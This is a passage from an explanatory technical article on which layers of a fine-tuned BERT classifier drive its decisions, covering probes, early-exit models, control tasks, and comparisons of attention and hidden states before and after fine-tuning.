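# Which layers drive classification in fine-tuned BERT, and what learned layer weights can show

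## How a BERT classifier works, and what it means for a layer to drive a decision

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns text into vectors, or lists of numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced it at Google in *BERT* and reported record results on eleven language tasks. It is commonly used to classify text. A developer adds a small output layer, trains the whole network on labelled examples, and gets a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. In BERT-base, the standard size, the text passes through twelve layers before it reaches the output layer. Researchers have long asked which of these twelve layers drive the decision, and the question has more than one meaning.

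### From a sentence to class scores

A sentiment classifier should label the sentence "The film was not bad" as favourable. A tokeniser first splits the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking up rare ones. BERT then adds a special token, [CLS], at the start and a separator token at the end, which brings this example to seven tokens. The maximum input length is 512 tokens.

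Each token's embedding is the sum of three learned vectors of 768 numbers: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. [CLS] always has the same piece, position and text marker, so its embedding is the same for every input. Any information about the sentence that the classifier uses must therefore reach [CLS] later, from the other tokens.

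Each BERT layer is a block of the Transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, moves information between tokens. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To compute a token's output, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, scales the resulting scores down by a constant, and uses a softmax function to convert them into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the average of all the values, weighted by these numbers. BERT-base does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, with different matrices, and merges the results. Through self-attention, the [CLS] token can take in information from words such as "not" and "bad". The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately.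 It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks it back to 768.

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. A residual connection adds the part's output to its input, and layer normalisation then rescales the sum. With x for the vector coming in and h for the vector going out, one layer computes

a = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))

h = LayerNorm(a + FeedForward(a))

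Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The outgoing vector h is the token's hidden state after that layer.

The classification head multiplies the final hidden state of [CLS] by a learned matrix with one row per class, giving one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 for "favourable" and −1 for "unfavourable" become about 95% and 5%. For two classes the matrix has 1,536 entries, compared with about 110 million parameters in BERT-base. The official model also has a small pooling layer between the last layer and the head. Since the head takes in only [CLS], it doesn't use the last-layer hidden states of "not" and "bad", and those words can affect the label only through what [CLS] collected from them in BERT's layers. *Attention Flows*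 (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visualisation tool that builds on this by tracing attention backwards from [CLS] at the last layer, one layer at a time.

Papers number the layers in two ways. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao, Pascual and colleagues, 2021) calls the embeddings layer 0 and the twelve blocks layers 1 to 12. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) numbers the same blocks 0 to 11, so its Layer-11 is the other paper's layer 12. This offset matters when two studies disagree about neighbouring layers.

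### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the usual tasks

BERT is trained in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training uses 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and the English Wikipedia, and it has two tasks. In the first, 15% of the tokens are selected, most of them are replaced with a mask symbol, and BERT predicts the originals. In the second, BERT predicts whether the second of two passages followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters, adds a new head with random weights, and trains everything together on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues needed three passes over the data for most tasks and at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU. They also warn in a footnote that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, since only the passage task has shaped it.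 This warning applies to any study that reads [CLS] from a model that has not been fine-tuned.

A handful of datasets recur in the research on layers:

| Task | Input | Output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one sentence from a film review | favourable or unfavourable | 67,000 |
| MNLI | two sentences | the first entails the second, contradicts it, or neither | 392,000 |
| IMDb | a whole film review, 292 tokens on average | favourable or unfavourable | 25,000 |
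| Yelp | a customer review, just under 180 tokens on average | two classes, or five | 560,000 or 650,000 |
| SQuAD | a question and a Wikipedia passage | the stretch of the passage that answers it | about 100,000 |

SQuAD differs from the other tasks because its head scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer. The decision therefore does not depend on [CLS] alone, and a layer pattern found on SQuAD may not hold for sentiment classification.

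Of three other models related to BERT, RoBERTa has the same architecture but a different training recipe. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues repeated BERT's pre-training and concluded that the original was "significantly undertrained". *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) lists the changes: 160 GB of text, which is more than ten times BERT's; a new choice of masked words on each pass; and no passage exercise. *ALBERT* (2019) uses one set of parameters for all layers. Its layers still produce different hidden states, but training layer 3 also changes layer 9. *ELECTRA* (2020) uses a different pre-training exercise, in which a second network, the generator, replaces some tokens with plausible substitutes and the main network learns to tell whether each token is original. The generator is discarded before the main network is fine-tuned.

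### What a layer outputs and what it adds

Because of the residual connections, "what layer 8 contains" can mean the hidden state after layer 8, which is the whole vector passed to layer 9. It can also mean the layer update, which is only what layer 8 added to the vector it received.

An invented classifier with four layers makes the difference visible. Its hidden states have four numbers instead of 768. One records the tone of the opinion word (+1 for "good", −1 for "bad"), one records negation (−1 with a "not", +1 without), one holds evidence for the label, and one holds everything else. Leaving normalisation out for the moment, the [CLS] vector for "The film was not bad" develops like this:

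| Layer | Layer update (tone, negation, label, other) | Hidden state after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, +4, 0) | (−1, −1, 4, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, +2) | (−1, −1, 4, 3) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, −3) | (−1, −1, 4, 0) |

Layer 1 gets the tone and negation values from the words "bad" and "not". Layer 2 multiplies these values together and then by four, which gives label evidence of +4. Layers 3 and 4 add nothing to the label evidence, so the residual connection carries it forward unchanged. The head uses only the label evidence and predicts favourable if it is above zero. The hidden state after layer 4 therefore predicts the label perfectly, even though layer 4's own update contributes nothing to it.

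*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and notes that information, once added, stays there until a later layer deletes it. However, the paper covers text-generating models and leaves out layer normalisation, an omission that matters more for BERT. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes designs that normalise the input to each part, without changing the running sum, from designs that normalise the sum after each addition. BERT does the latter, so its running sum is rescaled twenty-four times as it passes through the layers.

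In the invented classifier, normalising the hidden state after layer 2 (with no gain or bias) reduces the label number from 4 to about 1.59. Layer 3's update leaves the label number unchanged but makes another part of the vector larger, so normalising again after adding it halves the label number to about 0.80. The sign and the decision stay the same, but it is no longer quite true that layer 3 adds nothing to the label.

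The sum is still a usable approximation. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) proved in *How to Dissect a Muppet* that a BERT vector is exactly the sum of four terms, from the input embedding, the attention parts, the feed-forward parts and the biases, if each contribution is multiplied by the gains and divided by the standard deviations of every later normalisation. The terms are not independent of one another, because those standard deviations depend on the earlier hidden states. They also measured each term's share of the whole vector in pre-trained BERT-base, with the four shares summing to 1. The input embedding dominates at first, but its share falls to 0.045 by layer 12.

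A single step usually changes a token's vector only modestly, and the original embedding fades as many such changes and rescalings accumulate. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of each attention part, after the residual connection and normalisation, into what came from the token's own vector and what came from other tokens, then compared the lengths of the two pieces. Other tokens accounted for 18.8% on average in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, whereas attention weights alone would have suggested more than 95%. The share in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, and the analysis did not cover the feed-forward networks. Because most of the vector usually passes through each step, neighbouring hidden states will be similar whatever the layers between them compute.

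### Five questions under one name

The question "which layer drives a decision?" can mean five different things, and each has a different answer for the invented classifier once we add a training history. Suppose pre-training had already produced the multiplication in layer 2, because knowing whether an opinion is favourable helps to guess hidden words. Suppose also that layer 4 used to add +5 to the "other" number to prepare for predicting words, and that fine-tuning changed this to −3 and left layers 1 to 3 unchanged.

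| Question | Usual test | Answer for the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the label readable? | train a probe, a small classifier on frozen hidden states, at each layer | after layers 2, 3 and 4 |
| Where does fine-tuning change the model? | compare each layer before and after | at layer 4 |
| Which layers must be trainable? | freeze or reset some layers and train the rest | none: a new head is enough |
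| Which layers does the finished classifier need? | remove layers and measure the accuracy | layers 1 and 2 |
| Which layers does a learned weight favour? | let training set one weight per layer | any mixture of layers 2, 3 and 4 |

A simple probe fails on the output of layer 1. Tone and negation are both present there, but no weighted sum of the two sorts "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" correctly. That requires multiplying them, which layer 2 does. From layer 2 onward, a probe can read the label at every layer, because the later layers copy it. A researcher who trains probes could correctly report that the last layer does as well as any, but this result wouldn't show where the label was computed.

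Fine-tuning changed layer 4 the most, removing a number left over from word prediction. The head ignores that number, so removing it doesn't affect the label. Even with all four layers frozen as pre-training left them, a new head can learn to use the label number and reach full accuracy. Layer 2 needed no training because it was already right, so a layer can be important to the decision even if fine-tuning doesn't need to change it.

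Removing layers shows the differences between them most clearly. Removing layers 3 and 4 changes none of the labels. Removing layer 2 makes the classifier fail because the number that represents the label stays at zero. Removing layer 1 causes an equally bad failure because layer 2 then has only zeros to multiply, even though no simple probe finds the label in layer 1's output.

The learned weights are the least informative here. Suppose the head receives a weighted sum of the four hidden states, where the weights sum to 1 and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model, as in the usual layer-mixing design. Putting all the weight on layer 2 gives a label number of 4, as does putting it all on layer 4 or splitting it evenly among layers 2, 3 and 4. These weightings produce identical predictions, so they fit the training examples equally well, and which one training reaches depends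 on the starting values and the details of the optimiser. A learned weight of 0.9 on layer 4 would therefore not be evidence that layer 4 is more useful than layer 2 or 3.

A real BERT has twelve layers and 768 numbers, so several layers can build up a label together, and the five answers may then be closer to each other. In practice, they still differ. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) trained probes on the frozen layers of pre-trained BERT and found accuracy near chance for the first six layers on all of its tasks. That result alone would suggest that half the network is irrelevant. The same study then kept the pre-trained parameters of those early layers, reset all the others to random values, and fine-tuned the model. The early layers brought large gains in accuracy on every task. They may supply information that later layers turn into a label, as layer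 1 does in the invented case, or they may simply be a better starting point for training than random numbers.

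## Classifiers attached to single layers

The most direct way to compare layers is to attach a classifier to each one and measure its accuracy. Researchers have done this in three ways, which all give an accuracy for each layer but measure different things.

| Design | What training changes | What a good score at layer 6 means |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a frozen encoder | only the probe | a small classifier can read the label from the hidden states after layer 6 |
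| Model fine-tuned with its head on layer 6 | the head, the embeddings and layers 1 to 6 | six layers are enough if training fits them to the task |
| Multi-exit model | one head per layer and, in some versions, the encoder as well | the label is readable at layer 6 of a network that also classifies from layer 12 |

Fine-tuning the encoder improves accuracy substantially even when the classifier uses the same layer. Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, put a linear classifier on the last-layer [CLS] vector of BERT-base. Accuracy on IMDb was 88.0% with the pre-trained encoder frozen and 93.7% after they fine-tuned the whole network. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, the figures were 90.4% and 94.7%.

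### Fine-tuning with the head on a chosen layer

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on IMDb with the classification head attached to each of the twelve layers in turn. When the head is attached to layer 5, layers 6 to 12 do not affect the output and are not trained, so the model is in effect a five-layer network. Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, ran the same experiment on 4,845 sentences from financial news, classifying each as positive, negative or neutral for a company's share price.

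| Layer under the head | IMDb, test error (Sun and colleagues) | Financial news, accuracy (Araci) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.07% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 9.81% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 9.29% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 8.66% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 7.83% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 6.83% | 0.82 |
| 7 | 6.83% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 6.41% | 0.83 |
| 9 | 6.04% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.70% | 0.83 |
| 11 | 5.46% | 0.84 |
| 12 | 5.42% | 0.86 |
| All twelve | 5.44% (joined end to end) | 0.84 (averaged) |

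The last layer performs best in both columns, but only barely on IMDb. Three-quarters of the fall in IMDb error happens by layer 6. Going from layer 11 to layer 12 lowers the error by 0.04 percentage points, or ten reviews out of 25,000, while the sampling error on a test set of that size is about 0.14 points. The financial results are noisier. On a test set of about 970 sentences, the size Araci set aside, one standard error is a little over a percentage point, so the small reversals at layers 3 and 10 are probably noise, but the overall rise from 0.76 to 0.86 is too large to be. For comparison, always answering "neutral" would score 0.59.

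Combining layers brought no gain in either study. Sun and colleagues also tried joining, averaging or taking the maximum over groups of four layers. The last four layers gave errors of 5.42% to 5.44%, about the same as layer 12 alone. The first four gave 8.69% to 9.09%, slightly worse than layer 4 alone. The highest layer in each group did at least as well as the whole group, as one would expect if hidden states carry forward most of what earlier layers added.

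Araci points out that a head on a higher layer also means a larger trained model, which may simply be more powerful. This is the main reason not to read the table as a ranking of layers by how much information about sentiment they hold. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lists BERT-base at 66 million parameters with six layers, 87 million with nine and 108 million with twelve. Moving the head up changes the hidden state it receives, the number of processing steps before it, and the number of parameters that training can adjust. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes produced the improvement. Araci's other explanation is that the lower layers hold deeper semantic information that is harder to adapt to the task, which is the reverse of the usual view of BERT's layers.

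The design does measure how much depth a task needs, and IMDb needs surprisingly little. The one-layer model classifies 88.9% of reviews correctly, about the same as Matton and de Oliveira's classifier on all twelve frozen layers. The setups differ somewhat (the two fully fine-tuned models are almost a point apart), so the results are best treated as a tie. One layer may do this well because opinion words alone are enough to classify many reviews, and training can adjust the word embeddings to pick them out.

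Other tasks need more depth. Zhou and colleagues compared six-layer and nine-layer versions of BERT-base with the full twelve-layer model. Accuracy was 80.1%, 81.4% and 84.5% on MNLI, and 89.6%, 90.5% and 92.1% on SST-2, so on both tasks the last three layers added more than the three before them. The levelling-off on IMDb is therefore not a general property of BERT. It also does not show what happens when someone removes the top layers of a finished classifier without retraining, because here the lower layers had the chance to adapt.

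### Models with an exit at every layer

Researchers developed multi-exit models to make inference faster. If the head on layer 5 of a 12-layer model already classifies an easy sentence correctly, running the remaining seven layers wastes computation. An early-exit model attaches a head to every layer and uses a rule to decide when to stop for each input.

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, train such a model in two stages. They first fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way, with one head on the last layer. Then they freeze the encoder and that head, and train the heads on all the other layers. The added heads are in effect probes on a fine-tuned encoder, and they cannot change how it works. A new input then goes through these steps:

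1. The next layer runs, and its head computes a probability for each class.
2. The program computes the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability.
3. If the entropy is below a preset threshold, the program returns the most probable class and stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 1. An input that reaches the last layer gets the last head's answer.

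With an entropy threshold of 0.3, for example, an input with class probabilities of 60% and 40% (entropy 0.67) continues to the next layer, while an input with probabilities of 95% and 5% (entropy 0.20) stops.

On SST-2, this rule cut BERT-base's running time by 40% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On MNLI, it cut running time by only 25% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Xin and colleagues found that time saved rises roughly in line with layers skipped, so a 40% saving means that the average SST-2 sentence exited after about layer 7. An input can skip at most eleven of the twelve layers, so at least 44% of sentences exited before the last layer. For MNLI at the 25% setting, the same calculation puts the average exit after about layer 9, with at least 27% of inputs exiting before the last layer.

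Those shares are not a fixed property of the layers, because they depend on the threshold and on how each head compares with the ones below it. Few inputs left BERT-base at layer 11, where the head was no better than those before it. Layer 11 may still contribute to classification, since inputs that leave at layer 12 pass through it. Xin and colleagues also measured accuracy when every input had to leave at the same layer. Although the two models share an architecture, BERT-base improved fairly steadily with depth, whereas RoBERTa-base stayed flat or got worse for a few layers, then improved quickly and levelled off earlier than BERT-base.

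Zhou and colleagues' program, PABEE, uses agreement between layers instead of confidence to decide when to stop. A counter goes up by one whenever a head predicts the same class as the head below it, and returns to zero whenever the prediction changes. The program stops when the counter reaches a chosen number, called the patience. If the patience is 2 and the first five heads predict favourable, unfavourable, favourable, favourable, favourable, the counter goes 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and the program stops at layer 5. Unlike DeeBERT, PABEE trains the encoder and all the heads together on a weighted average of the heads' losses, in which the last head counts twelve times as much as the first. The encoder therefore learns to make the label readable early, so a good score at layer 6 of this model doesn't show that layer 6 of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT would do as well.

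In the main comparison, the patience was 6, so no input could leave before layer 7. ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast on average over eight tasks. That is about 7.6 layers per input, which implies that well over four-fifths of the inputs left before layer 12. ALBERT's average score on the development sets rose from 84.4 to 85.1. BERT ran 1.62 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.6% on MNLI and from 92.1% to 92.0% on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's middle layers perform worse because pre-training never connected them to an output.

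*BERT Loses Patience* explains that stopping early can improve accuracy by avoiding "overthinking", a term from earlier work on image classifiers for cases where a later layer spoils an answer that an earlier one had right. The main evidence comes from ALBERT on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task with 3,700 training examples. ALBERT's error rate rose after layer 10 even as its predictions became more confident, so the last two layers must have spoiled more answers than they corrected. This is one small dataset, and ALBERT is unusual because it applies the same parameters at every layer. The evidence is weaker for models whose layers have separate parameters. Xin and colleagues saw slight drops over the last layers of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in some cases, and RoBERTa-base gained 0.1 or 0.2 points from early exit on a few tasks.

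Overthinking is also not the only possible source of ALBERT's gain. The extra losses during training may have helped, or the agreement rule may work like a vote among several classifiers. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof in support of the rule. For a two-class task with n heads, patience t, an error rate of q for each intermediate head and p for the last, early exit improves accuracy if

n − t < (1/2q)^t (p/q) − p

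With n = 12, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a patience of 4 or more is enough. However, the proof multiplies the heads' error rates together, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. Xin and colleagues tried combining the predictions of several layers and found no significant benefit, because the predictions were highly correlated and the other layers rarely corrected a mistake. The inequality is therefore probably too generous for real models.

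Later work has mostly refined the stopping rule. *DE³-BERT* (2024) describes methods that combine confidence with patience and others that train a separate component to judge whether an early prediction is right. BERT-base is still the usual test model, and *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) compares exit rules on it over six tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. *ACL* (2026) changes the heads instead, which is more relevant to comparing layers. Its heads shrink the hidden states of all tokens to a smaller size, such as 64 numbers, and apply one more round of self-attention before reading [CLS]. This improved classification from intermediate layers, probably because the extra attention collected useful information from other tokens that upper layers would otherwise have moved to [CLS]. When layers are compared using heads that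 read only [CLS], a middle layer can therefore score poorly even if the information is present at other tokens.

### What probes find in pre-trained BERT

Many accounts of BERT describe its upper layers as "semantic", usually based on *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019). They trained probes on the frozen [CLS] vector after each layer of pre-trained BERT-base, using ten tasks that an existing test suite groups into surface, syntactic and semantic properties of a sentence. They concluded that surface properties appear in the bottom layers, syntactic properties in the middle layers and semantic properties in the top layers.

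| Property to predict | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9% | 96.2% (layer 3) | 69.5% |
| Which words occur | surface | 24.9% | 69.8% (layer 4) | 49.1% |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9% | 41.3% (layer 6) | 34.7% |
| Sequence of main phrases | syntactic | 63.6% | 84.1% (layer 7) | 76.5% |
| Disturbed word order | syntactic | 50.3% | 87.0% (layer 9) | 86.4% |
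| Tense | semantic | 82.2% | 90.0% (layer 9) | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | semantic | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% |
| Singular or plural object | semantic | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% |
| Randomly replaced noun or verb | semantic | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 53.9% | 78.7% (layer 9) | 74.9% |

Surface properties become harder to read in the upper layers. At layer 12, the probe for sentence length scored 21.4 points lower than the same probe on an untrained BERT with random parameters, so pre-training had made length harder to read there. Syntactic and semantic properties are much less clearly separated. Only one of the five semantic tasks peaks at layer 12, and two peak at layers 6 and 7, below the word-order task, which counts as syntactic. The tense score stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 upwards. The scores support a weaker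 claim, that surface details are easiest to read in the lower layers and most other properties from the middle layers onwards.

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, found a similar change by probing the vectors of individual words. In BERT-base, a simple probe could identify which word came second, fifth or ninth almost perfectly after layers 1 to 3, but from layer 4 its accuracy dropped sharply for later positions. Information about sentence structure became readable at about the same depth. They trained a probe to find the main auxiliary verb using only sentences in which it was also the first auxiliary, such as "the cat will sleep", and tested it on sentences such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", where choosing the first auxiliary gives the wrong answer. Accuracy was near-perfect from layer 4 to 11. The result didn't extend to every construction. Probes for the subject noun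 did well on "the queen bee can sting" but poorly on "the queen's bee can sting".

None of these tasks involves judging whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence entails another, and number and tense are far from what people usually mean by the semantics of a text. The encoders had also not been fine-tuned, and Jawahar and colleagues used the [CLS] vector, which Devlin and colleagues had warned is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence that a fine-tuned classifier makes its decision in the top layers.

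### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may mean that the hidden states express the property clearly, or that the probe learned the task from other information in them. For example, a probe for parts of speech could recognise the word "walk" and memorise that it is usually a verb.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and use that label for every occurrence, so "walk" might always be labelled an adjective. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

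The tests used ELMo, an earlier language model with two recurrent layers. A linear probe on the first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one intermediate layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the intermediate layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

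Selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. On real parts of speech, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut, and that this is easier to recover from the first layer because it is closer to the input. The same could happen in BERT, whose low layers preserve much information about individual words. A sentiment probe could count opinion words there. Small differences in probe accuracy between neighbouring layers are therefore hard to interpret without a control.

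Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" one fixed label, whereas the real task must distinguish the noun from the verb, so the control may be trivially easy for a probe that memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If the hidden states preserve word identity, they supply much of what the control task requires.

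Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original recipe to part-of-speech tagging, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a general baseline for probe accuracy. The recipe needs adapting for whole sentences, because a sentence rarely occurs twice and there is no fixed label to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one adaptation, for probes of large text-generating models. These probes could exploit a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that relies only on position is no more accurate on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For a sentiment probe, one could similarly shuffle labels among reviews with the same opinion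 words.

### Readable and used

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a layer contains information. The layer may only be passing on what an earlier one computed, as in the invented four-layer classifier. Real networks can also preserve information that their task does not need.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether high probe accuracy means that a model needs the probed property for its task. Models were trained on versions of a task that either required a grammatical property (tense, subject number or object number) or did not. In one experiment, the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, so the property could not have come from earlier training on other text. Probes recovered the property about equally well whether or not the task required it, so high probe accuracy did not show that the model needed it.

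A fine-tuned classifier need not represent tense, but it must represent the label somewhere, and it may do so in many places at once. Matton and de Oliveira trained a separate classifier on each of the 768 numbers in the last-layer [CLS] vector of their IMDb model. About 7% of the numbers, or some fifty, each gave an accuracy above 93% on its own, close to the 93.7% of the full vector. A probe of any one of these would correctly show that it contains the label. The classification head might still put almost no weight on that number, and removing it might not change a single prediction.

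## Comparing the layers before and after fine-tuning

To see what fine-tuning changes, researchers give the same text to pre-trained BERT and the fine-tuned version and measure how much each layer's output differs. Most of these comparisons find the largest differences in the last few layers. Some researchers have concluded that the task-specific processing happens there, but the comparisons alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

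### Changes in attention

Each BERT-base layer has twelve attention heads, which operate in parallel and are unrelated to the classification head. For every input, each head produces a grid of weights that records how much each token takes from every token in the input, so a seven-token sentence gives a grid of 49 weights. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compared these grids before and after fine-tuning on seven tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. They flattened each head's "before" and "after" grids into lists and computed the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the weights are identical. They then averaged the results over up to 1,000 examples per task.

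The last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks. The exception was QQP, the task of judging whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode task-specific features that account for the average 35.9-point improvement in scores.

The scores only weakly support the second half of that conclusion. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 49.1% on SST-2 and 31.7% on MNLI, about chance for two and three classes. A classification head with random weights would produce such scores whatever the encoder contained. Matton and de Oliveira's frozen encoder reached 88.0% on IMDb with a trained classifier, so much of the 35.9 points may come from training the head.

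Attention weights also don't fully describe a layer. They leave out the feed-forward network, and some differences between two sets of weights cancel out when the layer averages the value vectors. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) accounts for this cancellation by repeating the comparison with only the part of the attention that contributes to the output. The last two layers again changed most.

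A harder problem is that changes accumulate across layers. Layer 12 computes its attention from hidden states that already reflect the fine-tuning of layers 1 to 11. Even if fine-tuning adjusted every layer's parameters by the same amount, attention could differ most in layer 12 because its input differs most. This problem affects any method that compares outputs layer by layer, including comparisons of hidden states.

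### Representational similarity analysis

Hidden states are difficult to compare number by number. Fine-tuning could rotate all the vectors at a layer together, which would change every number but leave the tokens in the same positions relative to one another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this by comparing the relations between tokens. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, applied it to each layer of BERT-base as follows:

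1. Run the same text through the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model, and record the hidden states of the same 5,000 randomly chosen tokens at the layer in question.
2. For the pre-trained model, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens. This gives a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Make a second table for the fine-tuned model.
3. Keep only the entries above the diagonal of each table, since the others are duplicates or compare a token with itself. This leaves two lists of about 12.5 million similarities in the same order.
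4. Compute the Pearson correlation of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same in both models, and lower scores mean greater change.

An invented example with three words, and therefore three pairs, shows what the score responds to:

| Pair | Similarity before fine-tuning | Similarity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| good, fine | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| good, bad | 0.7 | −0.5 |
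| fine, bad | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the three words have similar vectors, perhaps because they occur in similar sentences. Fine-tuning on sentiment then moves "bad" to the opposite side of the space from the other two. This change is very useful for classifying sentiment, yet the correlation between the columns is still 0.89, because Pearson correlation ignores the average level of the similarities and the size of their spread, and the order of the three pairs has not changed. The correlation can therefore be high even when fine-tuning has made a change that matters a great deal to the task.

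Merchant and colleagues warn that the score can also fall because of changes that don't affect the model's behaviour. To reduce this risk, they pre-trained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on each task, and averaged the results.

### How far down the changes reach

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing, the task of finding grammatical links between words in a sentence, such as between a verb and its subject. They then compared each fine-tuned model with pre-trained BERT on sentences from Wikipedia.

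| Task | What the head uses | Where the hidden states diverge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | [CLS] only | mainly at layer 12; similarity is still 0.84 (± 0.02) at layer 11 |
| SQuAD | every token | after about layer 7 |
| Dependency parsing | every token | from layers 4 to 5 |

All three models changed most near the top and very little near the input. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) uses a related score and also finds that the top layers changed more than the bottom ones, both in BERT and in XLNet, a model that learns to predict words in varying orders. In XLNet, fine-tuning on any task also made the top layers very different from every layer of the models fine-tuned on other tasks.

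This pattern may come partly from how training works. Fine-tuning measures the error at the output and passes a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through the layers. If the signal weakens as it travels, the bottom layers will change least on any task. Merchant and colleagues give this as a possible first explanation of their result. A weakening signal can't explain the differences between tasks, though, because all three models have the same twelve layers and the signal enters at the top in each.

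Merchant and colleagues attribute those differences to the tasks. They suggest that grammatical information is clearest in the early layers, and that good parsing requires the model to bring it out in all the later layers too. This is plausible, but the design of the experiment could also explain the differences. The parsing and SQuAD heads use the last-layer hidden state of every token, so training directly affects all of those states. The MNLI head uses only the hidden state of [CLS], which appears once per input and is therefore rare in a random sample of 5,000 tokens. The upper layers could change the [CLS] vector considerably with little effect on the score. The three models also had different training schedules, with twenty passes over the data for parsing.

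The measured similarity also depends on the text used. The figure of 0.84 comes from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pre-training data rather than the sentence pairs in MNLI. When Merchant and colleagues used development examples from MNLI and SQuAD instead, the matching fine-tuned models differed significantly more from pre-trained BERT, though still mainly in the top layers. The trends were similar when they used only the first sentence of an MNLI pair or only the question from SQuAD, so the two-part input format was not the cause. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model represents the kind of text it was fine-tuned on and leaves it closer to pre-trained BERT on other text. The 0.84 figure is therefore probably too high for an MNLI classifier processing MNLI examples.

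### Whether the task needs the changes

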